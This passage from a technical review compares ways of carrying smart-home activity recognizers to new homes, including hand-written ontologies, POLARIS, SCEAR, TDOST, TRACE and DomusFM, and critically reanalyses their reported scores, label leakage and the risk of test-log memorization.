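| Rashidi and Cook | 3 | None to 1 day | 67% and 83% of templates matched correctly without labels | Not compared |
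| Feuz and Cook | 18 | A small amount | Better than the comparison methods in several situations | Among the comparisons |
| XLearn | 4 | About 6 windows | Nearly 85% accuracy, macro F1 above 75 | Worse |

The three results measure different things, so the table can't rank the methods.

XLearn limits negative transfer by keeping a separate model for each home. With few labels, one of the Amsterdam houses got better results when paired with another Amsterdam house than with the CASAS apartment. The choice of source home mattered less as labels accumulated, because each home's model relied more on its own labels.

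Researchers have tried to automate the choice of source home. The measures that Dhekane and Plötz describe include how many sensor types and positions two homes share, and how easily a classifier can tell the homes' data apart. Some also account for the number of residents and their routines. However, homes with closely matched sensors can still have residents with different habits, such as eating on the sofa, and a classifier might separate two homes only because one resident works more. Combining several source homes by weighted voting makes the recognizer less dependent on any one of them, but it can't help if none of their residents lives like the new one.

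## Hand-written activity knowledge as a portable alternative

A recognizer that learns nothing from a source home can't carry over the habits of that home's resident. Someone writes down what each activity involves, for example that making tea takes a cup, hot water and tea, usually in a kitchen, instead of fitting a model to a labelled log. XLearn used an ontology only to compare sensors, but an ontology can also define the activities themselves, and a program can then recognize them by logical deduction.

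### From a cup to a cup of tea

Liming Chen, Chris Nugent and Hui Wang set out this approach in *A Knowledge-Driven Approach to Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2011). Chen and Nugent (2019), in *Human Activity Recognition and Behaviour Analysis*, describe it in more detail. Their ontology arranges activities in a hierarchy, and each activity has properties such as a location, a container and a type of drink. A simplified version of the branch for tea looks like this, where ⊓ means "and" and ∃ means "at least one":

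MakeDrink ≡ Activity ⊓ ∃hasLocation.Kitchen ⊓ ∃hasContainer.Cup

MakeHotDrink ≡ MakeDrink ⊓ ∃hasHotWater.HotWater

MakeTea ≡ MakeHotDrink ⊓ ∃hasHotDrinkType.Tea

A second set of entries links each sensor to an object and a place, for example a contact sensor to a cup in the kitchen. When a sensor fires, the program adds the matching property to its description of the current situation.

| Sensor that fires | Property added | Narrowest activity that fits |
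|---|---|---|
| Kitchen door | Location: kitchen | None yet |
| Cup | Container: cup | Making a drink |
| Kettle | Hot water | Making a hot drink |
| Tea caddy | Type of drink: tea | Making tea |

To find the narrowest activity, the program uses a test called subsumption. An activity D subsumes a situation C, written C ⊑ D, if everything that fits C must also fit D. The program checks this by trying to construct a case that fits C but not D. After the cup sensor fires, it can't construct a kitchen activity that involves a cup but isn't making a drink, because the definition rules that out. But it can construct one that isn't making tea, since the cup might be for coffee. So the program reports "making a drink" and waits for more events.

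The order of events doesn't affect the final label, so a person can take out the tea before or after filling the kettle. An activity's definition can include a usual duration, such as 4 minutes for a drink and 15 for a meal, which the program uses to adjust its time window once it has tentatively identified the activity. When it recognizes an activity, it clears the collected events and starts again. If the window ends first, it abandons the attempt. *A Knowledge-driven Approach to Composite Activity Recognition in Smart Environments* adds rules about time for tasks that overlap.

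The system can also store how a resident makes tea, such as with whole milk and sugar. Chen and his co-workers want to help people with dementia finish what they have started, so the system compares the events so far with this profile and suggests the missing items. In 12 test runs by two actors, it recognized every activity and recommended the preferred objects. When one actor used skimmed milk, it still recommended whole milk.

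### What an installer has to rewrite

In a new home, the definition of tea can stay the same. The installer only has to rewrite the links between sensors and objects, one entry per sensor, using the sensor list and the floor plan. Nobody has to record or label anything first, so the system can work from the first day. The earlier naive Bayes example, by contrast, would need new estimates for all ten percentages.

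Adding an activity can take just as little work. *POLARIS* (Civitarese, Sztyler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a new rice cooker. Someone adds the cooker and its sensor to the description of the home, then defines "preparing rice" as preparing a hot meal with a rice cooker. A learned recognizer would need labelled examples of the new activity.

This argument assumes that the new home has sensors that can detect the objects in the definitions, and that its resident does the activities roughly as the definitions describe. A list of the home's sensors can confirm only the first assumption.

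### Results from prompted sessions

Chen and Nugent report that their system recognized 136 of 144 activities, or 94.4%. They tested it in a research laboratory at their own university with about 40 sensors, most of them contact sensors on individual objects. Three men, aged 25, 35 and 45, did eight activities such as making tea, brushing their teeth and watching television. An evaluator told each participant aloud when to start, and the participant then used the objects in a prescribed order, with about 30 seconds between actions.

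The men did each activity in three ways, twice each. The system recognized all 48 runs that followed the standard script. It recognized 44 of 48 when the men used the objects in a different order, and 44 of 48 when the researchers simulated a sensor fault.

The perfect score on the standard script mainly shows that the software worked, because the same researchers wrote the scripts and the definitions. A run also counted as a success as soon as the right activity appeared, even if earlier labels were wrong. The men started each activity on command, so the program didn't have to distinguish making tea from unrelated activities such as feeding a cat or answering the phone.

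Chen and Nugent also cite an experiment by Cook in which three learned models scored between 72% and 75% on 11 recordings from seven sites. They warn that such comparisons only make sense on the same activities and sensor data, so these results do not show that ontologies are 20 points better.

In their 2009 tutorial *Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, Chen and Biswas listed large-scale experiments, real-world use and uncertain data as open problems for the approach. Ten years later, Chen and Nugent still listed large-scale experiments as future work.

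### Where the definitions fail

Even in the laboratory, the sensors and receiver recorded only 779 of 804 object uses, or 96.9%. If the misses are independent, the system records all five events of a five-object activity about 85% of the time (0.969⁵). A definition that required all five would therefore fail about once in seven attempts.

A missing event does the most harm when the definition depends on it. When the researchers silenced the cup sensor, the system recognized tea in only three of six runs, probably because the cup marks the activity as making a drink. False events can do less damage. The system still recognized toothbrushing in all six runs with an extra signal from the soap.

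Activities that share objects are harder to tell apart. Tea, coffee and hot chocolate all use a cup and hot water, and often milk, so without a sensor on the tea caddy the program can only identify the activity as "making a hot drink". In a home like Aruba, with mainly motion and door sensors, it would detect little more than someone's presence in the kitchen.

Wemlinger and Holder (2018), in *Cross-environment activity recognition using a shared semantic vocabulary*, looked for a purely ontological system to compare with their own, but concluded that defining the activities in their 22 public datasets this way was "infeasible". They explain that successful ontologies depend on sensors placed to suit the definitions, whereas the researchers who equipped these homes expected to find activities from statistical patterns. Most of the public test homes therefore lack the sensor placement that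 portable hand-written definitions need.

Habits that the author didn't foresee cause errors even with good sensors. If a definition of making tea requires the kitchen, it will never match tea made by a resident who keeps the kettle in the bedroom. The author could drop that condition, but then carrying a cup from the sofa to the sink would also count as making tea. A looser definition fits more homes but separates fewer activities, and the author can't determine by logic alone how loose to make it.

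Chen and Nugent suggest starting with the hand-written definitions and adding patterns that a program finds in the resident's log. This could capture the bedroom kettle, but the system would need weeks of data from each home.

### Adding probabilities to the definitions

POLARIS keeps the hand-written knowledge but turns much of it into probabilities. Civitarese and colleagues illustrate the first step with a home that has sensors on a stove, a silverware drawer and a freezer. Their ontology links the stove to making hot meals and tea, the freezer to hot and cold meals, and the drawer to all three. POLARIS then divides each event's probability equally among the activities that use the object.

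| Activity | Stove | Silverware drawer | Freezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot meal | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Cold meal | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Tea | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

If all three sensors fire close together, the average is 0.44 for a hot meal and 0.28 for each of the other activities, so a hot meal is the first guess even if no single event is enough to identify the activity.

The equal split can also reduce error when residents have unfamiliar habits. In the earlier dining-table example, the source home's recognizer gave eating a probability of 80% everywhere, while the correct figures in the three other homes were 31%, 5% and 33%. An ontology that lists the table as a place for both eating and work would give 50% everywhere. This is closer to the truth in all three of those homes and worse only in the source home, although a probability of 50% doesn't help decide whether the resident is eating.

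POLARIS has to cut the log into segments before it can average the events. It starts a new segment when, for example, the resident changes rooms, stops using every object, or triggers an event that shares no possible activity with the one before. It then refines the first guesses with a Markov logic network, a set of logical rules with weights. If *x* is one possible account of which activities caused the events, its probability is

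P(x) ∝ exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x))

where nᵢ(x) is the number of times the account satisfies rule *i*, and wᵢ is that rule's weight. If two accounts differ only in that one satisfies a rule of weight 2 once more, that account is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. One such rule holds that events close together in time probably belong to the same activity.

Some rules in POLARIS have weights so large that the program in effect can't break them. If the stove is the only cooking appliance in the home, POLARIS deduces that every hot meal must include a stove event. This rule is useful while it is true, but if the stove's sensor fails, or the resident buys a microwave and nobody updates the ontology, the program can't recognize hot meals that produce no stove event.

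### The same data, with and without labels

Civitarese and colleagues compared POLARIS with learned recognizers on two datasets. The first came from a CASAS laboratory apartment, where 21 people each carried out eight set tasks, such as watering plants and making soup. They chose the order and could mix the tasks. The second covered 55 days in the flat of an elderly woman with mild cognitive impairment. Some of the POLARIS researchers had helped to collect this second dataset.

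The best practical learned model was a random forest, which in the laboratory trained on 20 people and labelled the data of the remaining one. In the flat, it trained on data from the same woman whose activities it labelled. POLARIS used no labelled examples to learn its activities. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100, including those for a version of POLARIS that took its knowledge from pictures on the web.

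| Recognizer | Laboratory apartment | Real flat |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 77 | 80 |
| POLARIS, live | 76 | 76 |
| POLARIS, processing the log afterwards | 78 | 76 |
| Live POLARIS with knowledge from web pictures | 61 | 66 |

POLARIS came within one point of the random forest in the laboratory and within four in the flat, a good result for a system that uses no labelled examples. In the flat, most of the gap came from taking medicine, where live POLARIS scored 81 and the random forest 91. The poor scores with web pictures suggest that careful hand-written knowledge matters. Researchers now also use language models for common-sense knowledge.

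The four-point gap leaves out eating. The only sensor related to eating was a presence sensor near the table, which also fired during every other activity. The ontology couldn't link that sensor to eating in particular, so Civitarese and colleagues excluded eating from the test. Scoring eating as zero would lower live POLARIS's average in the flat from 76 to 57. They give no random-forest score for eating, so including it could have widened or narrowed the gap.

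Labels may also have helped POLARIS indirectly. Civitarese and colleagues ran experiments to choose the weight of the rule about nearby events and one of the thresholds for cutting the log. If they used the test data for this, POLARIS might do somewhat worse in a new home.

The researchers used one ontology for both homes, which supports the claim of portability, but they extended it to cover the activities and objects in the study. They therefore didn't test a finished ontology in a home it wasn't written to cover. They also didn't test the random forest outside the home it was trained in. The results show that written knowledge can come close to local training with suitable sensors, but not how much better it is than a model imported from another home. To measure that, researchers would have to test the ontology, a locally trained model and an imported model in the same homes.

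### Shared features without written activities

Wemlinger and Holder's SCEAR system uses an ontology for the sensors and machine learning for the activities. Someone first draws each home's floor plan with its furniture and sensors, which takes about 30 minutes. The program works out which parts of the home each motion sensor covers, then estimates how strongly the current signals indicate each object or area. For example, when only the bedroom sensors are active during sleep, the bed gets a high value and the stove gets none.

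These values replace the sensor counts as the recognizer's input, so every home has the same features. But the classifier still learns when and how the source resident uses the bed, so SCEAR doesn't remove the problem of residents having different habits.

Wemlinger and Holder tested SCEAR on the first 30 days of 22 datasets from 20 homes. They reduced 116 activity labels to 29 and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each activity and each pair of source and target datasets. They report an average improvement of 39% per activity class over classifiers trained in the target home, but this does not mean that the imported classifiers were 39 points better.

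For each target dataset, Wemlinger and Holder took the best imported classifier for every activity and averaged the F1 scores over the activities. They did the same for classifiers trained on other days from the target home, which used conventional sensor features. They left out "Other", which is usually one of the local classifiers' best labels. The 39% is the average, over the 22 datasets, of

(SCEAR's macro F1 − local macro F1) / local macro F1

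A small gain can be a large percentage improvement when the starting score is low. In Milan, macro F1 rose from 5 to 13 out of 100, an improvement of 150%. Averaged over all 22 datasets, SCEAR scored about 16 and the local classifiers about 13, a gain of about 3 points, and both scores are low. When the average gives more weight to common activities, the reported relative improvement falls to 17%.

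Choosing the best source home also gives SCEAR an advantage that an installer wouldn't have. Each activity had up to 21 source datasets and four learning algorithms, and finding the best combination requires labels from the target home. Some of the winning combinations will have been lucky, as in the earlier example of choosing among 20 equally good settings, and this choice alone could easily produce a gain of 3 points. Wemlinger and Holder also acknowledge that finding each classifier's best threshold for predicting "yes" requires labels from the target home.

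The result also can't show whether the shared vocabulary or the extra source data helped, because the local classifiers used different features from SCEAR's. Training local classifiers on SCEAR's features would separate the two effects. Wemlinger and Holder mention promising early results from this but leave it for future work.

SCEAR did worse than local training in two datasets. In Cairo, neither approach worked well. In the 2009 recording of a student apartment called Tulum, macro F1 was 49 with local training and 29 with SCEAR. Wemlinger and Holder attribute this gap to the residents' timetable, which followed the university semester and which the local classifiers could learn. Local classifiers also tended to recognize sleeping well, because they could learn when a resident usually went to bed.

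Transfer often worked in only one direction. With decision trees, 78% of transfers beat a classifier that always predicted "yes". This includes the 46% of all transfers where the reverse also succeeded and the 32% where it didn't. The baseline is weak, since always predicting "yes" gives an F1 of only about 10 for an activity that fills 5% of the time. However, the test covers far more homes than most ontology studies. Wemlinger and Holder note that other researchers who combined ontologies with learning had tested on volunteers doing the same activities in the same place.

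### The cost of writing and maintaining an ontology

Drawing a floor plan takes much less work than labelling weeks of data, but someone also has to build the ontology behind it. The POLARIS ontology has 235 classes and 59 properties. Civitarese and colleagues built it by extending an earlier ontology, which took a skilled researcher one day. The effort per home is small if hundreds of homes share the ontology, but larger if each home needs its own expert.

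Researchers still do much of this work by hand. *Use-Case-Driven Ontology Modeling with the NeOn Methodology for Ambient Assisted Living* (Spoladore, Sacco and colleagues, 2026) describes an ontology for matching smart devices to a resident's needs. The team wrote a requirements document, reused and reworked existing ontologies where they could, and added rules, such as rules for identifying which devices suit a person with a given impairment.

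Bouchabou and colleagues warn that new rules may also break or bypass earlier ones. In the POLARIS example, adding a rice cooker means that the stove is no longer the only cooking appliance, so the rule that every hot meal needs a stove event must be removed. The program can deduce this itself, but only after someone has entered the rice cooker. Civitarese and colleagues expect that someone would also have to revise the ontology if a resident's health or habits changed.

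Civitarese and Bettini, who helped develop POLARIS, have since worked on the model of Fiori and colleagues, which uses several homes' logs instead of hand-written definitions to learn how objects, sensor types and rooms relate.

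## Describing sensors in words and using language models

POLARIS needed hand-entered knowledge, such as the fact that people use stoves for cooking. Language models have learned much of this knowledge from text, so researchers now use them to relate sensors in different homes. An installer then only has to describe each sensor in a few words.

A description of a sensor transfers to another home better than the sensor's name does. For example, the logs of the Aruba and Milan homes both contain a motion sensor called M007. On the floor plans that Thukral and colleagues used, M007 covers the first bedroom in Aruba and a desk in the workspace in Milan.

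| | Aruba | Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | M007 ON | M007 ON |
| Converted to a sentence | Motion sensor in first bedroom fired with value ON | Motion sensor in workspace near desk fired with value ON |

A recognizer that learned from Aruba's sensor names would treat work at Milan's desk as movement in a bedroom. If sentences describe the sensors instead, the desk event looks more like an event from Aruba's office.

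Describing sensors in words also loses detail. The simplest description gives the location of four of Aruba's motion sensors only as "in kitchen", so the recognizer can't distinguish between parts of the kitchen. In tests within Aruba, the recognizer using this description scored 92.8%, compared with 96.5% for DeepCASAS, which keeps the sensors separate.

### Classifying sentences

TDOST, the method of Thukral and colleagues, works in four steps:

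1. Someone reads each sensor's type and room off the floor plan, and a program uses them to write a sentence for every event.
2. A sentence encoder, a small language model that outputs numbers instead of text, turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An LSTM learns to assign activities to sequences of these lists, using the labelled log of the source home.
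4. In the target home, the same encoder and LSTM run unchanged on sentences made from the new floor plan.

The method uses all the labels from the source home and none from the target home. Its main encoder, all-distilroberta-v1, is a 2021 model with about 82 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It was trained on ordinary text, so it can give "near the cooker" and "near the stove" similar embeddings even if the source log mentions only a stove.

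Thukral and colleagues trained recognizers in one home and tested them in another, using all 12 ordered pairs of Aruba, Milan, Cairo and Kyoto7. The simplest version of their method averaged 56% accuracy, and DeepCASAS averaged 49%. When trained and tested in the same home, the simplest version averaged 84%, about 27 points higher. Replacing its encoder with the newer Sentence-T5 raised its accuracy in new homes by an average of 9 points.

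They also had GPT-4, released in 2023, write three sentences for each event, given the day of the week, the part of the day, and the sensor's type, location and state. With the time since the previous event added to each sentence, average accuracy rose to 61%.

GPT-4's sentences include the time of day, which the simple template leaves out, and they triple the number of training examples. These differences, rather than GPT-4's general knowledge, may explain the gain. Adding the part of the day to the simple template would show how much of the gain comes from the time alone.

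GPT-4 also adds guesses that can be wrong. In one example from Milan, the resident gets out of bed late on a Friday evening and walks to the bathroom. A bedroom motion sensor switches off five seconds before the one at the bathroom sink switches on. GPT-4 describes the bedroom event as a sign of "an undisturbed slumber", but a motion sensor switches off only after detecting movement, so the event is evidence that somebody was up. In the move from Cairo to Aruba, replacing the simple template with GPT-4's sentences lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 64.3%.

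### Why TDOST scored both 77% and 28%

The best version of TDOST reached 77.2% in Aruba after training in Milan. *TRACE* reran the method on the same transfer and reports 28.2%. The next table breaks down the difference.

| Test in Aruba after training in Milan | Windows | Unit of scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thukral and colleagues, GPT-4 sentences with time gaps | 100 events, cut by activity | Window | 77.2% |
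| Thukral and colleagues, simplest template | 100 events, cut by activity | Window | 63.8% |
| *TRACE* rerun | 30 events, continuous log | Window | 58% |
| *TRACE* rerun | 30 events, continuous log | Time | 28.2% |

The unit of scoring accounts for 30 of the 49 points, largely because the rerun missed all the sleep. In the original test, only about 400 of the 12,400 activity instances were sleep, so missing all of them would have lowered the score by about 3 points.

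The wording of the sentences may account for another 13 points. *TRACE* describes a recognizer that converts each event into one textual description, which seems closer to the templates than to GPT-4's three sentences. If so, a fair comparison would start at about 64%.

The windows and any other differences in training account for the remaining 6 points or so. This is surprisingly little, given how much Liu and colleagues' scores fell without annotated boundaries. One likely reason is that they left out "Other", which makes up about half of the test here and keeps the score up under both kinds of window.

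The label lists don't explain the gap, because after translation both studies use the same ones for these moves.

The recognizers trained in Kyoto7 had already done badly in the original test, where Thukral and colleagues report accuracies between 41% and 51% in Aruba. A program that always answered "Other" would score 54% if each activity instance counts once. The best version did beat that program on weighted F1, 51 to 38, so it had learned something about the named activities. The rerun's 7% therefore comes from a stricter test of an already weak recognizer. Kyoto7 provided only 477 instances of named activities to learn from, all produced by two people.

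The gap is even larger within Milan, where the simplest version scored 90.5% in the original test and 14.7% in the rerun. The random split matters here too, because Thukral and colleagues shuffled the activities before dividing them into training and test sets. The GPT-4 versions had a further leak, because each activity became three examples describing the same events in different words, and these were shuffled as well. If they were assigned at random, nearly four in five test examples would have had a reworded copy in the training data. Neither problem affects transfers between homes, because none of the training data comes from the test home.

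### Pretraining on the logs of several homes

TDOST uses an encoder trained on text, not sensor logs. DomusFM, a model by Fiori and colleagues, learns directly from sensor logs and uses a language model for only part of its input.

The method splits each event into attributes, such as "fridge", "contact sensor", "kitchen", "ON" and the time. A lightweight language model converts the words into numbers, and separate components convert the state and the time. Attention, a technique that lets a network learn which inputs are relevant to each other, then combines the attributes into one list of numbers for the event. A later stage adjusts this list based on the other events in the window.

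DomusFM's pretraining needs no activity labels. It uses contrastive learning, in which a model learns to give similar numbers to things that belong together and different numbers to things that don't. The model does this first for the attributes within an event, then for the events within a window. For example, it could learn that fridge and stove events often occur close together without learning that people call this "cooking".

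After pretraining DomusFM, Fiori and colleagues adapt it with 5% to 30% of the labelled training data from the held-out dataset. They can train only a small classifier on top of it or adjust the whole model.

Taking labels only from the target home avoids importing the source annotator's idea of "work" or "eating". The annotation time depends on the length of the log. With 200 training days, 5% is 10 days and 30% is 60. Rashidi and Cook estimate that each day takes at least an hour to annotate, so this would take at least 10 to 60 hours. Labels spread over the whole log would also cover more of the resident's life than labels from the first 10 days after installation.

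Fiori and colleagues report that DomusFM outperformed the comparison models at recognizing activities, predicting upcoming events and grouping similar windows of sensor data without labels. Its advantage was clearest when labels were scarce, which supports using pretraining to reduce the number of labels needed in a new home.

### Revising labels with a description of the resident

TRACE keeps a recognizer similar to TDOST and has a language model correct its answers. In a home with only fixed sensors, it works as follows:

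1. The recognizer labels windows of events, and a program converts these labels into one label per minute.
2. Hand-written rules summarize the rooms, objects and temperatures recorded in each minute. If no motion sensor fires, the last known room stays in the summary. If the last event came from the entrance and nothing else fires for three minutes, the summary places the resident outside.
3. The language model receives ten minutes of labels and summaries, along with a description of the home and the resident's habits. For each minute it chooses a label, gives the strongest alternative and adds a short reason.
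4. A second prompt adds the recent history. The model removes brief implausible changes, joins up interrupted activities and checks the result against the resident's routine.

Suppose the table sensor fires at 10 a.m. and the recognizer labels the activity "eating". If, according to the description, the resident works at the table in the morning and has lunch on the sofa, the language model can change the label to "working".

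The summaries help recognize sleep because they still place the person in the bedroom when hours pass without a sensor event. A language model can infer sleep from that location and the time of night, without having learned how often this resident turns over in bed.

The next table gives TRACE's scores by time, with "Other" included in macro F1.

| Tested in | Recognizer trained in | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
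|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba | Aruba | 85.9% | 52.0 |
| Aruba | Milan | 55.8% | 47.3 |
| Aruba | Kyoto7 | 49.8% | 24.5 |
| Milan | Milan | 54.0% | 29.1 |
| Milan | Aruba | 55.7% | 31.8 |
| Milan | Kyoto7 | 44.4% | 22.3 |
| Kyoto7 | Kyoto7 | 42.8% | 35.8 |
| Kyoto7 | Aruba | 36.0% | 13.8 |
| Kyoto7 | Milan | 38.7% | 18.7 |

The best case is the move from Milan to Aruba, where TDOST alone had a macro F1 of 14.6. TRACE raised it to 47.3, 5 points below its score with a recognizer trained in Aruba. Most of the improvement was in recognizing sleeping, relaxing and working.

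The language model did not improve accuracy when the recognizer was already good. When both were trained and tested in Aruba, TRACE scored 85.9% and TDOST 86.9%. *TRACE* claims the best results for all six moves, but TDOST was slightly more accurate in the move from Aruba to Kyoto7 (37.5% against 36.0%). TDOST got that score by answering "Other" almost all the time, so TRACE was still more informative.

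### Where the routine description came from

TRACE was almost equally accurate in Milan whether its recognizer was trained in Milan or Aruba. The rest of the system, including the description of the home and resident, must therefore have contributed much of the accuracy. If that description was based on labeled data from Milan, then even the test with the Aruba recognizer relied on labels from the target home.

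*TRACE* calculates the routines for the public homes from labelled data. Its account of the setup reports using "only the training split", which keeps the 20 test days out of the description. But in a move from Milan to Aruba, "training split" could refer to either home, and the account doesn't specify which.

If the routine came from Milan, the language model was checking the Aruba resident's behaviour against another person's habits, such as their bedtime and usual chair, and an accuracy of 55.8% would be impressive. If it came from Aruba, the researchers had used up to about 199 labelled days from the target home to work out when and where its resident did things. The system as a whole would then have relied on data from Aruba, even though the recognizer was new to that home.

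The second reading fits the design better, since the design calls for a description of the actual user and home. It would also help explain why the source of the recognizer mattered so little in Milan. Neither point is conclusive, and until someone settles the question, the 55.8% is not comparable with TDOST's 28.2%, which used no labels from Aruba.

TRACE's lead was small on MARBLE, where it had no routine description. MARBLE is a collection of scripted recordings that include phone and smartwatch data, and its sessions are too short to reveal a routine. TRACE had a weighted F1 of 82.7, compared with 80.9 for the better of two existing recognizers. However, the existing recognizers were already doing well, so there was less to correct.

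### The studio test, with and without training

The studio apartment is a cleaner test because the residents' routines came from questionnaires and the researchers used the studio's activity labels only for scoring. The recognizer was trained on data from Milan, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini revised the recognizer's labels.

The researchers also tested ADL-LLM there, a zero-shot recognizer, which means it gets no labelled examples. Gabriele Civitarese, Michele Fiori and co-workers presented it in 2025. It has a language model choose the activity directly from the sensor observations. The version in the table is the TRACE team's reimplementation, which also uses GPT-5-mini.

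| System in the studio | Labelled logs used | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL-LLM | None | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| TDOST | Milan | 34.2 | 21.1 |
| TRACE without the wristband | Milan | 51.3 | 45.1 |
| TRACE without the resident's routine | Milan | 71.6 | 45.5 |
| Full TRACE | Milan | 80.2 | 58.9 |

The full system used wristbands to record both residents' movement and heart rate, data that most homes wouldn't provide. Without the wristbands, weighted F1 fell by 29 points, and the score for sleep fell from 98 to 68 and the score for relaxing from 93 to 31. The fairest comparison for a home with only fixed sensors is therefore 51.3 for TRACE against 34.2 for TDOST. That is still a clear gain, but the data come from two people over about 50 hours.

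ADL-LLM's weighted F1 is low. A program that always answered "sleeping" would get about 27, based on the minutes recorded for each activity. But that program's macro F1 would be only 8, so ADL-LLM recognized much more than the most common activity.

The zero-shot recognizer, which queries the language model directly, was best at activities that involve particular objects. It scored 52 for cooking, compared with 16 for TDOST and 36 for the full TRACE system, which uses the language model to correct a recognizer from Milan. The cooking result covers only 84 minutes, so it may not hold elsewhere. The zero-shot recognizer was much worse than TDOST at recognizing sleep, scoring 42 against 67, perhaps because the sensors provide little to interpret at night.

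TRACE's performance depended heavily on the choice of language model. In a single run with each model, weighted F1 was 80.6 with GPT-5-mini and 78.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (released in April 2025) when Qwen reasoned before answering. Without the reasoning step, Qwen scored 38.3. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from July 2024, scored 21.6. All these models are now more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models could do.

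*TRACE* estimates that running its system day and night, with two queries every ten minutes, costs $0.55 a day with GPT-5-mini, or about $200 a year. Each query takes around 15 seconds, which is acceptable for a daily activity record but slow for an alarm. The queries also send summaries of the resident's movements and habits to an outside company. Running Qwen3-32B locally avoids this but requires a dedicated graphics processor.

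### Comparing events with the names of activities

In *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (2025), Dhekane and Plötz object to this dependence on an outside service. They propose a zero-shot method that uses language embeddings, the lists of numbers that a sentence encoder produces, instead of prompting a language model.

The idea is to embed a description of the sensor data and a description of each activity, and then choose the activity whose embedding is most similar. A common measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

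similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If a description of motion near the stove and an opening fridge has a similarity of 0.6 to "preparing a meal", 0.3 to "washing dishes" and 0.1 to "sleeping", the program answers "preparing a meal". It has no activity examples from any home, so it can't have learned another resident's habits from them.

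The method depends on what people usually write about. Text about dining tables is mostly about meals, so a description of motion at the table will probably be closer to "eating" than to "working". Rewording the activities might improve the match, but no general wording could indicate that a particular resident works at the table.

### Simulating residents

Language models can also generate training data. In *AgentSense* (Leng, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents act as residents of simulated homes while virtual sensors record data. The aim is to train recognizers on more homes and ways of living than researchers could afford to record.

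Simulation makes data easy to label, because the program that directs an agent to cook can record cooking as the label. It also lets researchers separate causes that vary together in real logs, and no two homes in the public datasets allow as clean a comparison. Researchers could keep the floor plan fixed and move the resident's meals from the table to the sofa, or keep the habits fixed and change the sensors.

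The variety of simulated residents is limited by the instructions and the language model. If nearly all of them eat at a table, the training data will be as narrow in this respect as data from a single home, only in larger quantity. The simulations may also be too tidy, since real people stop halfway through cooking to answer the door and real sensors sometimes fail.

To measure how much of this carries over to a real home, a study could train a recognizer only on simulated homes and test it on a real home's continuous log. Adding labels from the target home makes the recognizer more useful, but then the simulation accounts for only part of the score.

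### What words leave out

Sensor descriptions don't include the resident's habits. In the studio, ADL-LLM, TDOST and the version of TRACE without a routine description all scored zero for recognizing work, even though GPT-5-mini associates tables with work.

A language model can supply a sensible first guess about how an average person behaves. This is useful when the alternative is a detailed record of one other person, but the guess can be wrong about a particular resident, as can the assumptions in a hand-written ontology.

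Asking the resident is an easy remedy, but the answers go out of date. TRACE keeps its description fixed but lets clear sensor evidence override it. The researchers acknowledge that the system can't tell whether repeated mismatches come from a new habit, a temporary change or a faulty recognizer. They suggest updating the description from confident predictions and checking important changes with the resident or a carer, but leave this for future work.

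Descriptions in words can also leave out physical differences between sensors. Two sensors described as "in bedroom near bed" may cover different areas, and one may miss a person who is lying still. TDOST's sentences don't include a sensor's range or how often it usually fires. An installer could add such details, but the source home's descriptions would need them too, and the recognizer would need to train on enough homes to learn what difference they make.

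### Test homes in the training data

Large language models may have been trained on some of the published material about the public test homes. The CASAS logs have been online for years, and papers about them reprint labelled excerpts and floor plans. A model that had memorized part of Aruba's log could score well there without being any better in a home absent from its training data.

The small number of public datasets increases the risk. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 132 papers, describes most sensor datasets for activity recognition as small, curated and specific to their setting. Researchers therefore reuse data from the same few homes, and text about those homes accumulates.

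The risk that a language model recalls memorized labels differs between systems. TDOST's sentence encoder outputs numbers instead of an activity, and the sentences contain no sensor identifiers, so there is little chance for label recall. For the GPT-4 versions, Thukral and colleagues also replaced the full date with the day of the week and the part of the day. They didn't test whether GPT-4 had memorized the logs. TRACE's prompts contain timestamps, which could make a public log easier to recognize if they include the date. The studio recordings are less of a concern because they come from the researchers' own apartment.

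Researchers could check for memorization by giving a model several lines of a public log and asking for the next ones. They could also shift all the dates by a whole number of weeks and rename the sensors, which leaves the evidence about the resident's activities almost unchanged. A large fall in accuracy after these changes would suggest that the model had been relying on memory. Testing on a newly recorded home is more expensive, but it would also catch memorization that these changes don't disrupt.

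It is easier to check whether DomusFM was trained on data from the target home. Its researchers choose the sensor logs for pretraining and can exclude that home, so the only remaining uncertainty is about the text used to train its small language model.

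## Several residents, visitors and pets

Most of the recognizers described so far give each window a single label, as if one person had triggered every event in it. In a shared home, two people's events arrive in the same log with nothing to separate them. Here are eight invented seconds from a flat where the bathroom is next to the bedroom and the kitchen is about eight seconds' walk away:

| Time | Sensor | New state |
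|---|---|---|
| 07:30:00 | bedroom motion | ON |
| 07:30:02 | kitchen motion | ON |
| 07:30:04 | bathroom motion | ON |
| 07:30:06 | fridge door | OPEN |
| 07:30:08 | bathroom tap | ON |

Two people could easily produce this log, with one getting up and washing while the other makes breakfast, whereas one person would have to cross the flat four times in eight seconds. A recognizer that treats the five events as one window has evidence for both activities but can report only one.

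Deciding who triggered each event is called data association. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Cumin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a mapping from each event to a set of residents. For example, the set contains two residents if they walk through a door together, and is empty if the weather changes a temperature reading.

The number of ways to match sensor events to residents grows exponentially with the number of events. If one of two residents triggered each of 20 events, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible assignments. If both could have triggered an event together, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Walls and walking times rule out most of these, but often leave more than one. For example, if the residents meet in the hallway, and then the kitchen and bathroom sensors fire, either person could have gone to either room.

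Swapping the two residents' names throughout an assignment of events doesn't change how well it fits the walking times, so movement alone can at best separate the log into two streams. Identifying the husband's stream requires a label or some knowledge of his habits.

### Labelling events one at a time

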